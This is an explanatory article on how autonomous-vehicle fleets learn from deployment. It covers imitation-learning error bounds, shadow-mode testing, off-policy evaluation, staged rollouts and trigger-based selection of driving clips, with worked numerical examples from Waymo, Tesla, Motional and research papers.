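# Learning from fleet deployment when the errors that teach are dangerous

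## Why a fleet learns from its own mistakes

Fleet learning means improving one shared AI system with the experience that its many working copies gather. A company that operates thousands of robotaxis, warehouse robots or chatbot sessions usually runs the same software in all of them. When one copy makes an error, the company can record it, train the software to do better and send the new version to every copy. A wrong turn by one robotaxi can change how all the others drive a few weeks later, whereas a human driver's wrong turn teaches nobody else.

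The policy is the part of the system that learns. It is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, and is now usually a trained neural network. In a car, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the outputs are steering, acceleration and braking.

### The learning loop

Suppose road workers have closed a motorway exit ramp with a row of cones. An approaching car's map still shows the ramp as open, its training data included few such closures, and it drives between the cones. Getting from that error to a repair takes seven steps.

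1. Operate. The car drives its ordinary route and makes the error in real traffic.
2. Record. Its computer stores the last seconds of sensor data, along with the path it had planned.
3. Select. Most driving is uneventful and nobody can study all of it, so software or a person picks out this clip, perhaps because the car braked hard or the passenger complained.
4. Label. A person or another program marks the cones as a closure and adds the right action, which was to stay on the motorway.
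5. Retrain. Engineers add the clip, and others like it, to the training data and train the policy again.
6. Test. They try the new version on recorded and simulated closures, and on ordinary drives too, since a change that cures one fault can cause another.
7. Release. Every car receives the new version, including cars in cities where this kind of closure has never come up.

Real cars do make this error. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, issued the recall after several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The size of the recall points to a drawback of sharing one policy, which is that the cars share faults as well as repairs.

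Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's version of the loop. A program called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains on them, tests the result in simulation, and releases it only if a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds feedback from riders and local communities as another source of flags. This feedback matters because the Critic, the simulator and the driving policy all derive from one model, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, had already described much the same cycle as a "data engine" in a talk summarised by Morris (2019) in *Andrej Karpathy Talks Tesla Autopilot & Multi-Task Learning*.

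The loop continues because of the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common. Suppose a thousand kinds of odd event each happen once in a million miles. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year will meet any particular kind about once a century, but will meet one kind or another about ten times a year. A fleet that covers a million miles a week meets each kind about once a week. Waymo's cars cover several million miles a week. Even so, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that keep running into situations they have no script for.

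Expanding to new cities widens a system's operating domain, which is the set of places, times and conditions in which the company allows it to run. In a wider domain, the system meets more of the rare situations in the tail. It also puts more third parties at risk, meaning people who neither make nor use the system but can be harmed by its errors. The workers behind the cones are third parties, and they did not agree to take part in the system's training.

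### Two kinds of automated car

Automated cars differ in who has to catch an error. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses a scale from 0 to 5. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* puts at Level 2 a car that continuously steers, accelerates and brakes while its driver remains fully responsible. At Level 4 the system is fully responsible within limited service areas, and the car needs no human driver. (At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be available to take over on request.)

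*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard maintained by the engineering body SAE International, defines these levels. It assigns roles based on how the system is designed, not how the driver behaves, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. According to NHTSA, even the most automated cars available to consumers require the driver's full attention. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4.

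A supervised car and a driverless one produce different records of the same mistake. In the supervised car, the driver may brake before anything happens, which protects people and supplies a correction to learn from, but the record then doesn't show what the car would have done next. In the driverless car, no driver intervenes, so the record shows what followed the mistake. Waymo argues that human supervision and simulation can both mask new situations, and that there is no substitute for miles in which the system alone is responsible. The company sells driverless rides, so it has a reason to rank driverless miles highest, but research on imitation gives its argument some independent support.

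### Why recordings of good driving are not enough

The obvious way to train a driving policy is to record good drivers and train a network to reproduce their actions. Researchers call this imitation learning, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning. Recordings are plentiful, and making them doesn't require any crashes.

Recordings of careful drivers show the car in the middle of its lane nearly all the time. Suppose a policy trained to imitate them steers slightly wrong and the car ends up half a metre to the right. The training data hold few examples from that position, so the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong too, and may take the car further out, where there are no examples at all. The mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift, and the build-up of errors that follows is called compounding error.

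*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the problem back to Pomerleau's 1988 work, the beginning of imitation learning. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a widely used driving simulator, still starts from the same problem: a competent driver must have a low error on recorded driving, but a low error is not enough to show that a driver is competent.

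More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, using a racing game in which a simple controller learned to copy a person's steering from the game image. Extra laps by the person brought no improvement, because the laps were all alike and contained almost no recoveries from mistakes. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because no demonstration had started from that position.

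The remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), has the teacher label the situations that the learner itself reaches. The teacher drives first, and the learner trains on the result. Then the learner drives, and the teacher says what it would have done in each situation. Those pairs join the earlier data, the learner trains again on everything, and the process repeats. In the racing game, each round added one lap of data, and after 15 rounds the controller no longer fell off the track. A fleet does something similar on a large scale, since the deployed policy determines which situations arise and the labels come afterwards.

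### What the 2011 result says

Ross and colleagues also put the difference into mathematics. Divide a drive into T steps, and let each step cost between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible), so that a whole drive costs at most T. Let e be the average probability that the imitator picks a different action from its teacher, in the situations that the teacher's driving produces. Then, by a theorem they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell:

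expected cost of imitator ≤ expected cost of teacher + e × T²

Now suppose the policy has the error rate e in the situations that its own driving produces. In that case:

expected cost of learner ≤ expected cost of teacher + u × e × T

The term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. With e = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 10 under the first formula and 0.1 under the second. With T = 1,000 steps, the limits rise to 1,000 (the highest cost possible) and 1.

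The square comes from a worst case in which all the risk falls on the first step and the imitator never recovers. An error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps gives 0.1 expected errors. If all of that risk falls on the first step, the imitator has a one-in-ten chance of losing all 100 steps, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps. If the risk is spread evenly over the drive, the expected loss is about 5 steps, because later errors leave fewer steps to lose. If the policy instead loses only one step per error and then recovers, the expected loss is 0.1 steps.

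Both formulas give upper limits, and a given imitator may do far better than the first one allows. In the first formula, e refers to the teacher's situations, and ordinary training on recordings can make it small. In the second, e refers to the learner's own situations. Making it small there takes repeated rounds, roughly in proportion to u × T, and a teacher who can answer for any situation, however strange. The proof for DAgger also requires the training objective to be strongly convex, which suits the simple controllers of 2011 but not deep networks.

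The factor u matters most for safety. It is small when a good driver could recover within a few steps, such as after a slight drift in the lane. It can be as large as T when one wrong action, such as turning across a cyclist's path, ruins the rest of the drive. The second formula then gives 100 × 0.001 × 100 = 10, the same as the first, so the guarantee is weakest for the mistakes that hurt people.

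### How far it holds for modern systems

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that plain imitation can also keep its total error growing only in proportion to T. The proof assumes that the imitator is trained with the logarithmic loss and uses one policy at every step, that the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the network can represent the teacher exactly. Under these conditions, their bound on the chance that the imitator departs from the teacher anywhere in a drive depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their length. They nevertheless expect that learning from the situations the imitator itself gets into often helps in practice, for reasons the theory is still too coarse to capture.

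The last condition is hard for a car to meet. Human drivers use knowledge that cameras do not supply, and a network may be unable to copy decisions that depend on it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors grew strongly with task length under plain imitation, and less strongly under DAgger. Its results suggest that the learner's inability to match its teacher is a more basic cause of this growth than a shortage of data.

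Steering adds a further difficulty because a steering angle is always a little off, whereas the 2011 analysis treats each action as either right or wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that for such actions the error of a simple, smooth imitator can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that damps out disturbances. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this, and policies that commit to several actions at a time can reduce it. Errors compound much less when choices are discrete, like the words of a text, so a chatbot need not have the worst version of the car's problem.

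Recent evidence comes from driving itself. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) studied SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, in simulation. Collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes on one benchmark, and near-collisions were far more frequent when the model drove than in its training data. They let the model drive, had a stronger program (the teacher) take over around failures, and trained the model on the data they collected. The driving score on long routes doubled from 22 to 44, and the success rate in unfamiliar scenarios rose from 55% to 66%. Not all of that gain comes from the choice of situations, since they also improved the teacher. The standard teacher needed improving because, in roughly 30% of the moments before a collision, its own plan would still have ended in one.

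### The dilemma

A policy has to drive before anyone can learn which situations it gets into. The first versions make the most mistakes, so there is the most to learn from them. In the racing game these mistakes did no harm, because a kart that fell off the track reappeared in the middle of it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes a Waymo executive on how real roads differ: "You have to deal with the consequences of it."

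The policy therefore often learns most from situations in which someone may be hurt, possibly a road worker or cyclist who had no say in taking the risk. If developers avoid all such situations, the policy remains untrained for them, but waiting for them to happen puts other people in danger. Developers try to avoid both problems by running a new version without letting it act, simulating dangerous situations, limiting what the system may try, letting people step in, and releasing the system in stages.

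## Running a new version silently beside the one in control

A company can learn something about how a new version would drive without letting it drive. It installs this candidate in cars that a person or an older version controls, and records what the candidate would have done. Engineers call this shadow mode.

### How shadow mode works

1. The car's cameras and other sensors send the candidate live data, the same data it would receive if it were driving.
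2. The candidate computes how it would steer, accelerate and brake. These outputs go to a log. They do not reach the actuators, the motors and valves that move the steering and the brakes.
3. A program compares the candidate's outputs with what the driver did and flags large differences, such as hard braking by one and not the other.
4. The car stores these disagreements with the sensor data from the seconds around them, and sends back the ones that meet conditions set by the company.

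A candidate version running silently cannot cause a crash, however bad it is, and a large fleet can test it on millions of miles of ordinary traffic.

Tesla described an early version in September 2016, when it planned to rely more on radar for emergency braking. A road sign above a rise or a bridge where the road dips often looks to radar like an obstacle in the car's path. Under the plan, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016), the cars would at first only record where such objects stood and silently compare the moments when they would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless ones. Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, another copy of the text, includes the next stage, in which the cars would begin to brake mildly once the data showed that false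 braking would be rare.

A month later Tesla extended the idea to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. According to Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in 'Shadow Mode'*, new cars would log when Autopilot would have acted and compare this with what the driver did. Tesla hoped the statistics would help persuade regulators that the system was safe.

### Checking a prediction and judging a decision

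People use "shadow mode" for two tests that differ in what they can establish. One checks a prediction against what happened next. In an example from Karpathy's 2019 presentation to investors, a network running silently in Tesla's cars predicts whether a vehicle in the next lane is about to cut in, and a program checks a few seconds later whether it did.

This test works because the company can see whether the other vehicle cut in, whatever the network predicted. The prediction never leaves the computer, so the other vehicle can't react to it. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles cut in during a week, and that the network gave 1,200 warnings, of which 900 were right. Then a quarter of its warnings were false, and it missed a tenth of the cut-ins. The company has to count both errors, since a network that rarely gives a warning can have few false ones but miss many cut-ins. The result also applies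 only to the way the car was driven during the test. A candidate that left longer gaps than the human driver might lead more vehicles to cut in.

The other test, which Tesla announced in 2016, evaluates decisions that nobody carried out. When the candidate and the driver disagree, either may be wrong, or both actions may be fine, as when one would change lanes now and the other ten seconds later.

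Later events sometimes show whether the candidate or the driver was right. If the candidate would have braked for a bridge and the driver passed safely under it, the braking was unnecessary. It is harder to judge the candidate when the driver brakes for a child and the candidate would not have braked at that moment. The candidate might have braked half a second later and stopped in time, or it might have hit the child. We can't tell which from the log, because the driver's braking changed what happened next.

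### What the log leaves out

In the closed motorway exit example, suppose a person is driving and stays on the motorway, but the candidate would have taken the ramp. A tenth of a second later the candidate receives images from the motorway, and its next plan may be good. The log records a brief disagreement about steering, but not how the candidate would have behaved among the cones or whether it would have stopped before it reached the workers.

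The driver, in effect, corrects the candidate at every step, so small errors never build up. Of the two error rates in the formulas of Ross and colleagues, shadow mode can measure only the less useful one, for situations that the driver's own driving produces. The car never visits the situations that the candidate would get itself into. (Recorded chatbot conversations have the same gap, since each user was replying to the old model's answer.)

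### Estimating one policy from another's records

Off-policy evaluation can sometimes fill part of this gap. It uses records made under one policy to estimate how well another would do. The classic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded drives that the candidate would have been likely to produce, and less to the others.

We can estimate a candidate's near-miss rate from human drivers' records before it has driven at all. For example, suppose the only decision is whether to brake at a yellow light, and human drivers face it 1,000 times. They brake 200 times, with 2 near misses, and drive on 800 times, with 40 near misses, so their near-miss rate is 42 in 1,000, or 4.2%. The candidate would brake 80% of the time, while the drivers braked 20% of the time, so each braking record counts 80/20 = 4 times. Each record of driving on counts 20/80 = 0.25 times. The candidate's estimated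 near-miss rate is (2 × 4 + 40 × 0.25) / 1,000, or 1.8%.

For a drive of T steps, the weights multiply:

weight of a drive = (c₁ / d₁) × (c₂ / d₂) × … × (c_T / d_T)

estimated score of candidate = average over all recorded drives of (weight × score of the drive)

Here c₁ is the probability that the candidate would take the action recorded at step 1 in the situation recorded there, and d₁ is the probability that the driver would take it. The response of other traffic to a given action does not depend on which policy chose it, so the probabilities of those responses cancel out and nobody needs to know them.

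The method has conditions that are hard to meet in driving. The probability that a human driver would take a given action isn't known, so someone has to estimate it. The records must include whatever influenced the driver, or the weighting will match situations that only look alike. The driver must also at least sometimes do what the candidate would do, because if no driver ever took the closed ramp, no weighting of the records can show what happens there.

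Long sequences also leave few usable drives. Suppose the candidate always takes one definite action in each situation, and the driver matches it with probability 0.9 at each of 50 steps, which is five seconds of driving at ten steps a second. The chance of a match throughout is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Each matching drive gets a weight of about 194, and all the others get zero because the candidate would never have produced them.

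With 10,000 recorded drives, only about 50 count. If the candidate would fail in one drive out of 1,000, those 50 will usually include no failure, and the estimated failure rate will be zero. About one time in twenty they will include a failure, and the estimate will jump to about 2%, twenty times too high. The method is right on average, but any single estimate is nearly useless. With closer agreement between driver and candidate, the same problem appears on longer drives. A driver who matches the candidate at 99% of steps still matches it throughout only about one minute-long drive in 400.

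Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, show how erratic the results can be. They tested a standard variant, which multiplies the weights up to each step, on a small 20-step grid puzzle where the true score was about 3. Its mean squared error was 9.7 with 100 recorded runs, 1,661 with 200 and 294 with 500. A few runs with enormous weights can cause swings like these. On recorded traffic, with drives of up to 80 steps, the same variant was numerically unstable in every setting, as was a "doubly robust" method, which combines weights with a learned model of outcomes.

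One way to avoid the long product is to compare how often the two policies visit each combination of situation and action, without regard to the path that led there. The weight is then a single ratio:

weight = how often the candidate would meet this situation and act this way / how often the records contain it

The numerator of this ratio has to be estimated from a model of how the car and its surroundings behave, because the candidate has not driven. If the records never contain a combination that the candidate would reach, the denominator is zero. Li and colleagues call such regions "audit blind spots". More records from the same driver may not help. In their driving experiment, going from 500 recorded drives to 2,000 reduced the typical error only from 0.040 to 0.038.

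### How far scores on recordings predict driving

Shadow mode is a form of open-loop evaluation, which scores a policy on situations that someone else's driving produced. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions change what happens next, either in a simulator or on a road. Open-loop tests are fast and repeatable, so developers want to know whether a version that does well in them will also drive well.

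Traditional open-loop scores measure distance. Average displacement error is the average gap between the policy's planned path and the recorded driver's path, and final displacement error is the gap at the end. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, report that neither score correlated reliably with closed-loop driving in earlier research. For example, a policy that waits behind a parked lorry, where the driver went around it, may plan a safe path several metres from the recorded one, while another may stay within 20 centimetres of the driver's path and clip the lorry's mirror.

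In *Closed Loop Metrics for Earth Observation*, Ren discusses more favourable evidence from a Waymo report. As developers used more computing power to train the models, prediction error on recordings fell, and so did the number of failures in closed-loop simulation. Ren concludes that better prediction appears to translate into safer simulated driving, but notes that the failure count seemed to level off at the highest levels of computing power. These findings are compatible with Wang and colleagues' account. Within a family of models that differ mainly in size, lower error on recordings may well go with better driving, but it is a weaker guide for comparing systems of different designs or finding the few failures that remain in a good one.

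*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop tests. Before the evaluation, software reconstructs each recorded scene in three dimensions and renders it from positions the car might have reached, such as half a metre to the side of the driver's path. Scoring the policy from these positions too tests whether it can recover from a small error, and does not require simulating a whole drive.

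Tesla has become more guarded about its offline tests since 2016. According to industry watcher Sawyer Merritt's summary of a talk by the company's head of AI, evaluation is the hardest challenge because models that do well offline may still fail on the road. Tesla now also replays past failures in a learned simulator.

*Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for European approval of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, relies on driving in which the system acts and a person supervises. It lists nearly 2 billion miles by customers in 2025 and 793,000 miles by Tesla's engineering fleet in eight European countries. Tesla attributes no collision in the engineering fleet's miles to the system's performance. The evidence also includes more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities.

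### Handing over control in small steps

Since recordings leave these gaps, a candidate eventually has to control something. Researchers have tried several ways to limit how much.

Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, made a learned policy pass a check each time before it could drive. The policy had to merge onto a motorway in a simulator, and on its own it collided in 48% of attempts, even after long training. For each nearby car in turn, the check simulated one second in which that car braked, kept its speed or accelerated. If too many of these simulations ended in a collision, a simple lane-following program drove instead. Such a program is a fallback, an action or older policy that developers trust to be safe. The check greatly reduced collisions. When Hart and Knoll allowed more simulated collisions before the fallback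 took over, the learned policy drove and crashed more often. Because the check looks only one second ahead, it also can't catch a mistake that takes five seconds to cause a collision.

Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, use the name "shadow mode" for something bolder, in which the learner does take control some of the time. It learns by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and it works beside an existing controller, the baseline. Gassert and Althoff tried two rules for choosing which of the two acts:

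- The learner outputs a number between 0 and 1 along with its proposed action. If the number is above a set threshold, the learner acts, and otherwise the baseline does.
- The learner estimates the total future reward that would follow from each proposed action, known as the Q-value. The action with the higher Q-value goes ahead.

The task was to move a point across a square to a goal, usually with a wall somewhere in the square. The baseline headed straight for the goal and got stuck whenever the wall was in the way. A learner without a baseline failed to learn the task. The learner and baseline together did better than the baseline alone, and still used the baseline's action in over 90% of steps. The learner mostly took over behind the wall, where the baseline was stuck, and handed control back afterwards.

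This division of labour is attractive for a car because the new policy acts only where it seems to improve on the old one. But both rules use the learner's own outputs to judge when it is good enough to act. Under the Q-value rule, more of the learner's actions went ahead early in training, because its estimates began as random numbers. In the toy task, a move into the wall left the point where it was, but on a road some independent check would have to hold the learner back during that early period.

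Li and colleagues aim for less: a small number of trials, called probes, chosen to fill the holes in existing records. They measure the holes with a mismatch score:

mismatch = sum, over all combinations of situation and action, of (candidate's frequency)² / (frequency in the data)

The score is 1 if the data match the candidate's behaviour, and it grows without bound as the share of the data covering something the candidate does approaches zero. Suppose there are only two combinations and the candidate would spend half its time in each, but the data are split 99% to 1%. The score is 0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01, or about 25. If probes change the split to 90% and 10%, it falls to about 2.8. Li and colleagues' limit on the squared error is proportional to the score divided by the number of runs, so this change lowers the limit as much as collecting nine times as many runs would. Their program searches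 for the probe policy that minimizes the score using only situations a car can get into, and updates that policy after each batch of probes.

The test used recorded human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and a candidate trained by reinforcement learning. The score penalised leaving the road or overlapping another road user. With 1,000 recorded drives and no probes, the typical error in the candidate's estimated score was 0.038. Adding 50 designed probes reduced it to 0.011, while running the candidate itself 50 times reduced it only to 0.023. The probes' advantage shrank as the number of trials rose, and almost vanished at 200. In one of the seven settings, running the candidate itself did slightly better.

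These probes took place in a simulator, where a collision does no harm. On a road, each one would put an unfamiliar policy in control in the situations that the records cover least. The method also estimates an average score, which a rare crash hardly changes. Li and colleagues leave probes aimed at the worst outcomes to future work.

Companies more often hand over control through limited releases. They can restrict how strongly a system acts, as with Tesla's plan to begin with mild braking, or where it runs, who uses it and who supervises it. Tesla's robotaxi service began this way in Austin in June 2025. Understanding AI's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis* draws on more than 16 hours of driving filmed by Tesla enthusiasts who had early access from the company. InsideEVs later reported that the cars had begun running there without human safety monitors, and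 that Tesla expected to add Dallas, Phoenix and Miami in 2026.

A limited release can also give a fairer comparison than ordinary fleet records. Tesla's customers choose when to switch the system on, and the company acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It therefore calls its comparisons observational. If a company gave the new version to a random selection of cars and kept the old version in the rest, these differences would tend to even out.

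The last safeguard is rollback, which means returning every car to the previous version if the new one does badly. To do this quickly, the company needs a working copy of the old version and a way to reach every car, and it must decide in advance which events would trigger a rollback. Rollback also brings back any faults the new version had fixed. It limits how many people a bad release can hurt, but it can begin only after the cars show some sign of trouble, and it can't protect the people involved in the first crash.

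## Choosing which moments the fleet sends back

A company can fix only the errors its engineers see, and most of what a fleet records never leaves the cars. In 2021 a Tesla had eight cameras, each taking 36 colour pictures a second at 1,280 by 960 pixels, according to *Tesla Vision*, a viewer's notes on a talk by Karpathy. That is about a gigabyte per second before compression. Elluswamy (2025), Tesla's current head of AI, said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that 500 years of driving is more data than the company could ever store.

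A company that uploads everything pays to store and label the uneventful parts before discarding them, as *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) points out. Companies with large fleets therefore make the first selection in the car, using triggers, which are conditions the car checks to decide which moments to save and send back.

### How a trigger works

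The car's computer keeps the last several seconds of sensor data in a rolling buffer, overwriting the oldest data as new data arrive. When a trigger fires, the computer copies the buffer to storage. The clip therefore includes what led up to the event, such as the reason the car braked, which a recording started at the moment of braking would miss.

Several kinds of condition can set off a trigger, and each misses something.

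| Condition | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement passes a limit | Hard braking, an impact | A mistake made at steady speed |
| A person takes over | The driver grabs the wheel | A mistake the driver doesn't notice |
| Two sensors or models disagree | The radar detects a car and the camera does not | An error they share |
| A prediction turns out wrong | A vehicle cuts in without warning | A road user the network never detected |
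| A requested object or scene appears | A tyre on the road, a tunnel exit | Anything nobody requested |

Engineers can combine conditions. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, build each trigger from yes-or-no tests joined by AND and NOT, for example:

save if (more than five people in view) AND (rain) AND NOT (car stationary)

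Writing such rules normally takes someone who knows the car's signals and software well. In this system, a safety engineer types a request in everyday language, and a language model translates it into a small, restricted language that people can check. The resulting rules were more consistent and ran faster than when the same model wrote unrestricted code, and they detected the requested scenes about as well.

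Tesla patented a way to handle requests such as "a tyre on the road" with less computation than running a second large network. According to the patent abstract quoted by Electrek, a small classifier reads intermediate numbers that the driving network computes from camera images and produces a score, which helps determine whether the car transmits the data. Because those numbers already describe the scene, the classifier can learn from a small set of examples. codecompass00 adds in *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* that the car can run a tunnel-exit classifier only when its map shows a tunnel ahead, and that Tesla can send out a new classifier without changing the driving software.

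In a 2024 patent from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, the fleet's managers send the cars triggers that carry priorities (Niu and Gaikaiwari, *Systems and techniques for prioritizing collection and offload of autonomous vehicle data*). If a clip's priority is high enough, the car stops driving so that it can process the data. The patent describes a design and doesn't show that Cruise's cars ever did this.

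### Tesla's seven rounds

Karpathy described Tesla's trigger-based collection in unusual detail at a computer vision conference in June 2021. Tesla wanted its cars to judge distance and speed from cameras alone, so that it could stop fitting radar. About 20 people spent four months on the data. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports 221 triggers, all written by hand. Some fired when the cameras' readings didn't match each other or the radar's. Others fired on scenes the engineers expected to be hard, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on the roof, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021).

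In each round, Tesla ran the new network in shadow mode on customers' cars and collected the clips that the triggers selected. The engineers corrected the labels, turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions, added similar examples to the training data and retrained. After seven rounds they had a million ten-second clips with six billion labelled objects, filling 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes).

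That averages 1.5 gigabytes and 6,000 labels per clip, presumably because each object is labelled again in successive frames. At ten seconds per label, one person working without a break would need about 1,900 years to label them all. Tesla used programs to do most of the labelling and people to check and correct it.

These programs can be more accurate than the network in the car because they label with hindsight. The car has to estimate another vehicle's position immediately, on a small computer. A program in a data centre can use a much larger network and play the recording forwards and backwards. If dust hides the vehicle ahead for a second, the program can track the vehicle before and after that and fill in the gap. Motional's *Auto-labeling With Offline Perception* (2021) gives the example of distant lights at night, which could be an approaching car or street lamps. The next few seconds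 of the recording show which they are.

Motional, a robotaxi developer, reports that automatic labelling cut the time to annotate new driving data from weeks to hours, so it could retrain on an unexpected road closure the same day. Hindsight is less useful for labelling decisions, because it can show where the cones stood, but someone still has to judge whether the car should have slowed down, changed lanes or stopped.

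### Searching recordings that already exist

A trigger catches only what happens after engineers install it. Motional, which has a smaller fleet, can search detailed driving logs in the cloud, including those from old drives. Its *Mining For Scenarios To Help Better Train Our AVs* (2022) describes software that gives each road user in the logs hundreds of searchable attributes, such as type, speed, lane and distance from the car. When Motional expanded to Santa Monica, its cars began to meet many more pedestrians carrying surfboards, which its data from other cities lacked.

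*Learning With Every Mile Driven* (Motional, 2021) describes how engineers search for scenes in which a jaywalker was close to the car and the system predicted the person's movements badly. People label the scenes in which the car failed to detect someone properly, while the offline system can label those in which only the car's prediction was poor. Motional then retrains the system and deploys the new version only if it does better both on a special set of pedestrian scenes and on the data as a whole. The company also picks simulation tests from moments when a car braked lightly or swerved, or when the safety driver took over.

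Targeted collection can work well once engineers know which data they lack. Alavian, Cui and Wang (2022), in *Improving Machine Learning Models for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a driving policy at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, that had many front collisions in evaluation. Sorting thousands of scenes by type of failure showed that the policy often didn't stop behind the car ahead. They added more examples of cars slowing behind other cars to the training data, and front collisions fell to a third of their earlier level.

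Old failures also remain useful as tests. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, shows one of the failures Tesla replays, in which a car came too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night and the driver intervened. With newer software, the car leaves more room.

### One useful clip in 1,250

When an event is rare, even a good trigger sends back mostly false alarms. Suppose the event happens once in a million miles and the fleet drives 30 million miles a day. The trigger catches 80% of the events and gives a false alarm once every 1,000 miles. (Tesla's customers drove about 29 million miles a day with its supervised system in late April 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).)

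events per day = 30,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 30

true clips = 0.8 × 30 = 24

false clips = 30,000,000 / 1,000 = 30,000

precision = 24 / (24 + 30,000) ≈ 0.08%

Precision, the share of saved clips that show the event, is about one in 1,250 here. Recall, the share of events that the trigger catches, is 80%. Raising recall to 100% would add only six clips of real events a day and leave precision at 0.1%. When events are this rare, the false-alarm rate determines almost all of the workload.

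At 1.5 gigabytes each, these clips come to 45 terabytes a day, which is manageable to upload. If the fleet averages 30 miles an hour, sending back all its driving would take about 540 petabytes a day, or 360 times Tesla's entire 2021 dataset. Reviewing the clips is harder than uploading them. If a person spends 30 seconds on each, a day's clips take 250 hours, or about ten hours for every real event.

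A second filter reduces how much people have to watch. If a larger model in the data centre keeps 95% of the true clips and rejects 99% of the false ones, people are left with about 23 true clips and 300 false ones, which they can watch in less than three hours.

Engineers could also make the trigger stricter. If it caught only 40% of events but gave a false alarm once every 100,000 miles, it would return 12 true clips and 300 false ones. The fleet could make up the number of true clips by collecting for twice as many days, but the classifier would still tend to miss the events that look least like its examples, and those may be the most useful for training the driving policy.

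### Errors that set off no trigger

Suppose a robotaxi fails to detect a cyclist at dusk and passes 40 centimetres away at a steady 30 miles an hour. The car doesn't brake or hit anything. The log shows an empty lane, so a search for cyclists won't return the clip. Unless another sensor or model detected the cyclist, or someone complains, the company has no reason to look at this moment.

Safety statistics based on what the car senses have the same gap. Tesla reports 74–84% fewer automatic emergency braking events with its supervised system than in Teslas that people drove with active safety features on. That is useful evidence about the hazards the cars detected, but a car can't automatically brake for a hazard it doesn't detect, so the count would not include the cyclist at dusk.

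When asked after the 2021 talk whether Tesla could generate its triggers automatically, Karpathy said he thought this would be very hard, because general triggers "will not correctly represent the error modes". Someone had to realise that tunnels were a problem before anyone could write a trigger for them. Comparing predictions with what happened needs less foresight. Cruise noted in a talk abstract published by MLconf that the rule "cars follow their current lanes" is right most of the time, and that the real challenge is the rare exceptions, such as U-turns and bicycles swerving into traffic. Checking for failed predictions can find these exceptions without anyone listing them beforehand, provided the system was already tracking the car or bicycle.

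The gap can also carry over into testing. If the triggers return no examples of cyclists at dusk, the next version trains without them and passes tests that don't include them either.

### Finding failures nobody asked for

Novelty detectors try to avoid the need for a list. They measure how far a scene lies from the training data and save the ones that lie far away. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, point out that most such detectors keep a fixed idea of what is normal until the next retraining. If electric scooters are missing from the training data, the ten-thousandth scooter scores as high as the first. They propose scoring each clip against the data collected so far:

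value of a clip = how much it narrows the gap between the data collected and the data wanted

A system that values each moment by what it adds to the dataset would give almost no value to the ten-thousandth scooter. Building and testing such a system on real vehicles is largely left to future work. It would still measure what the dataset lacks rather than what the car gets wrong. Dancers in feathered costumes on the Las Vegas Strip are novel, but the car may handle them perfectly well, while a cyclist on an ordinary street may not register as novel even if the car makes a mistake.

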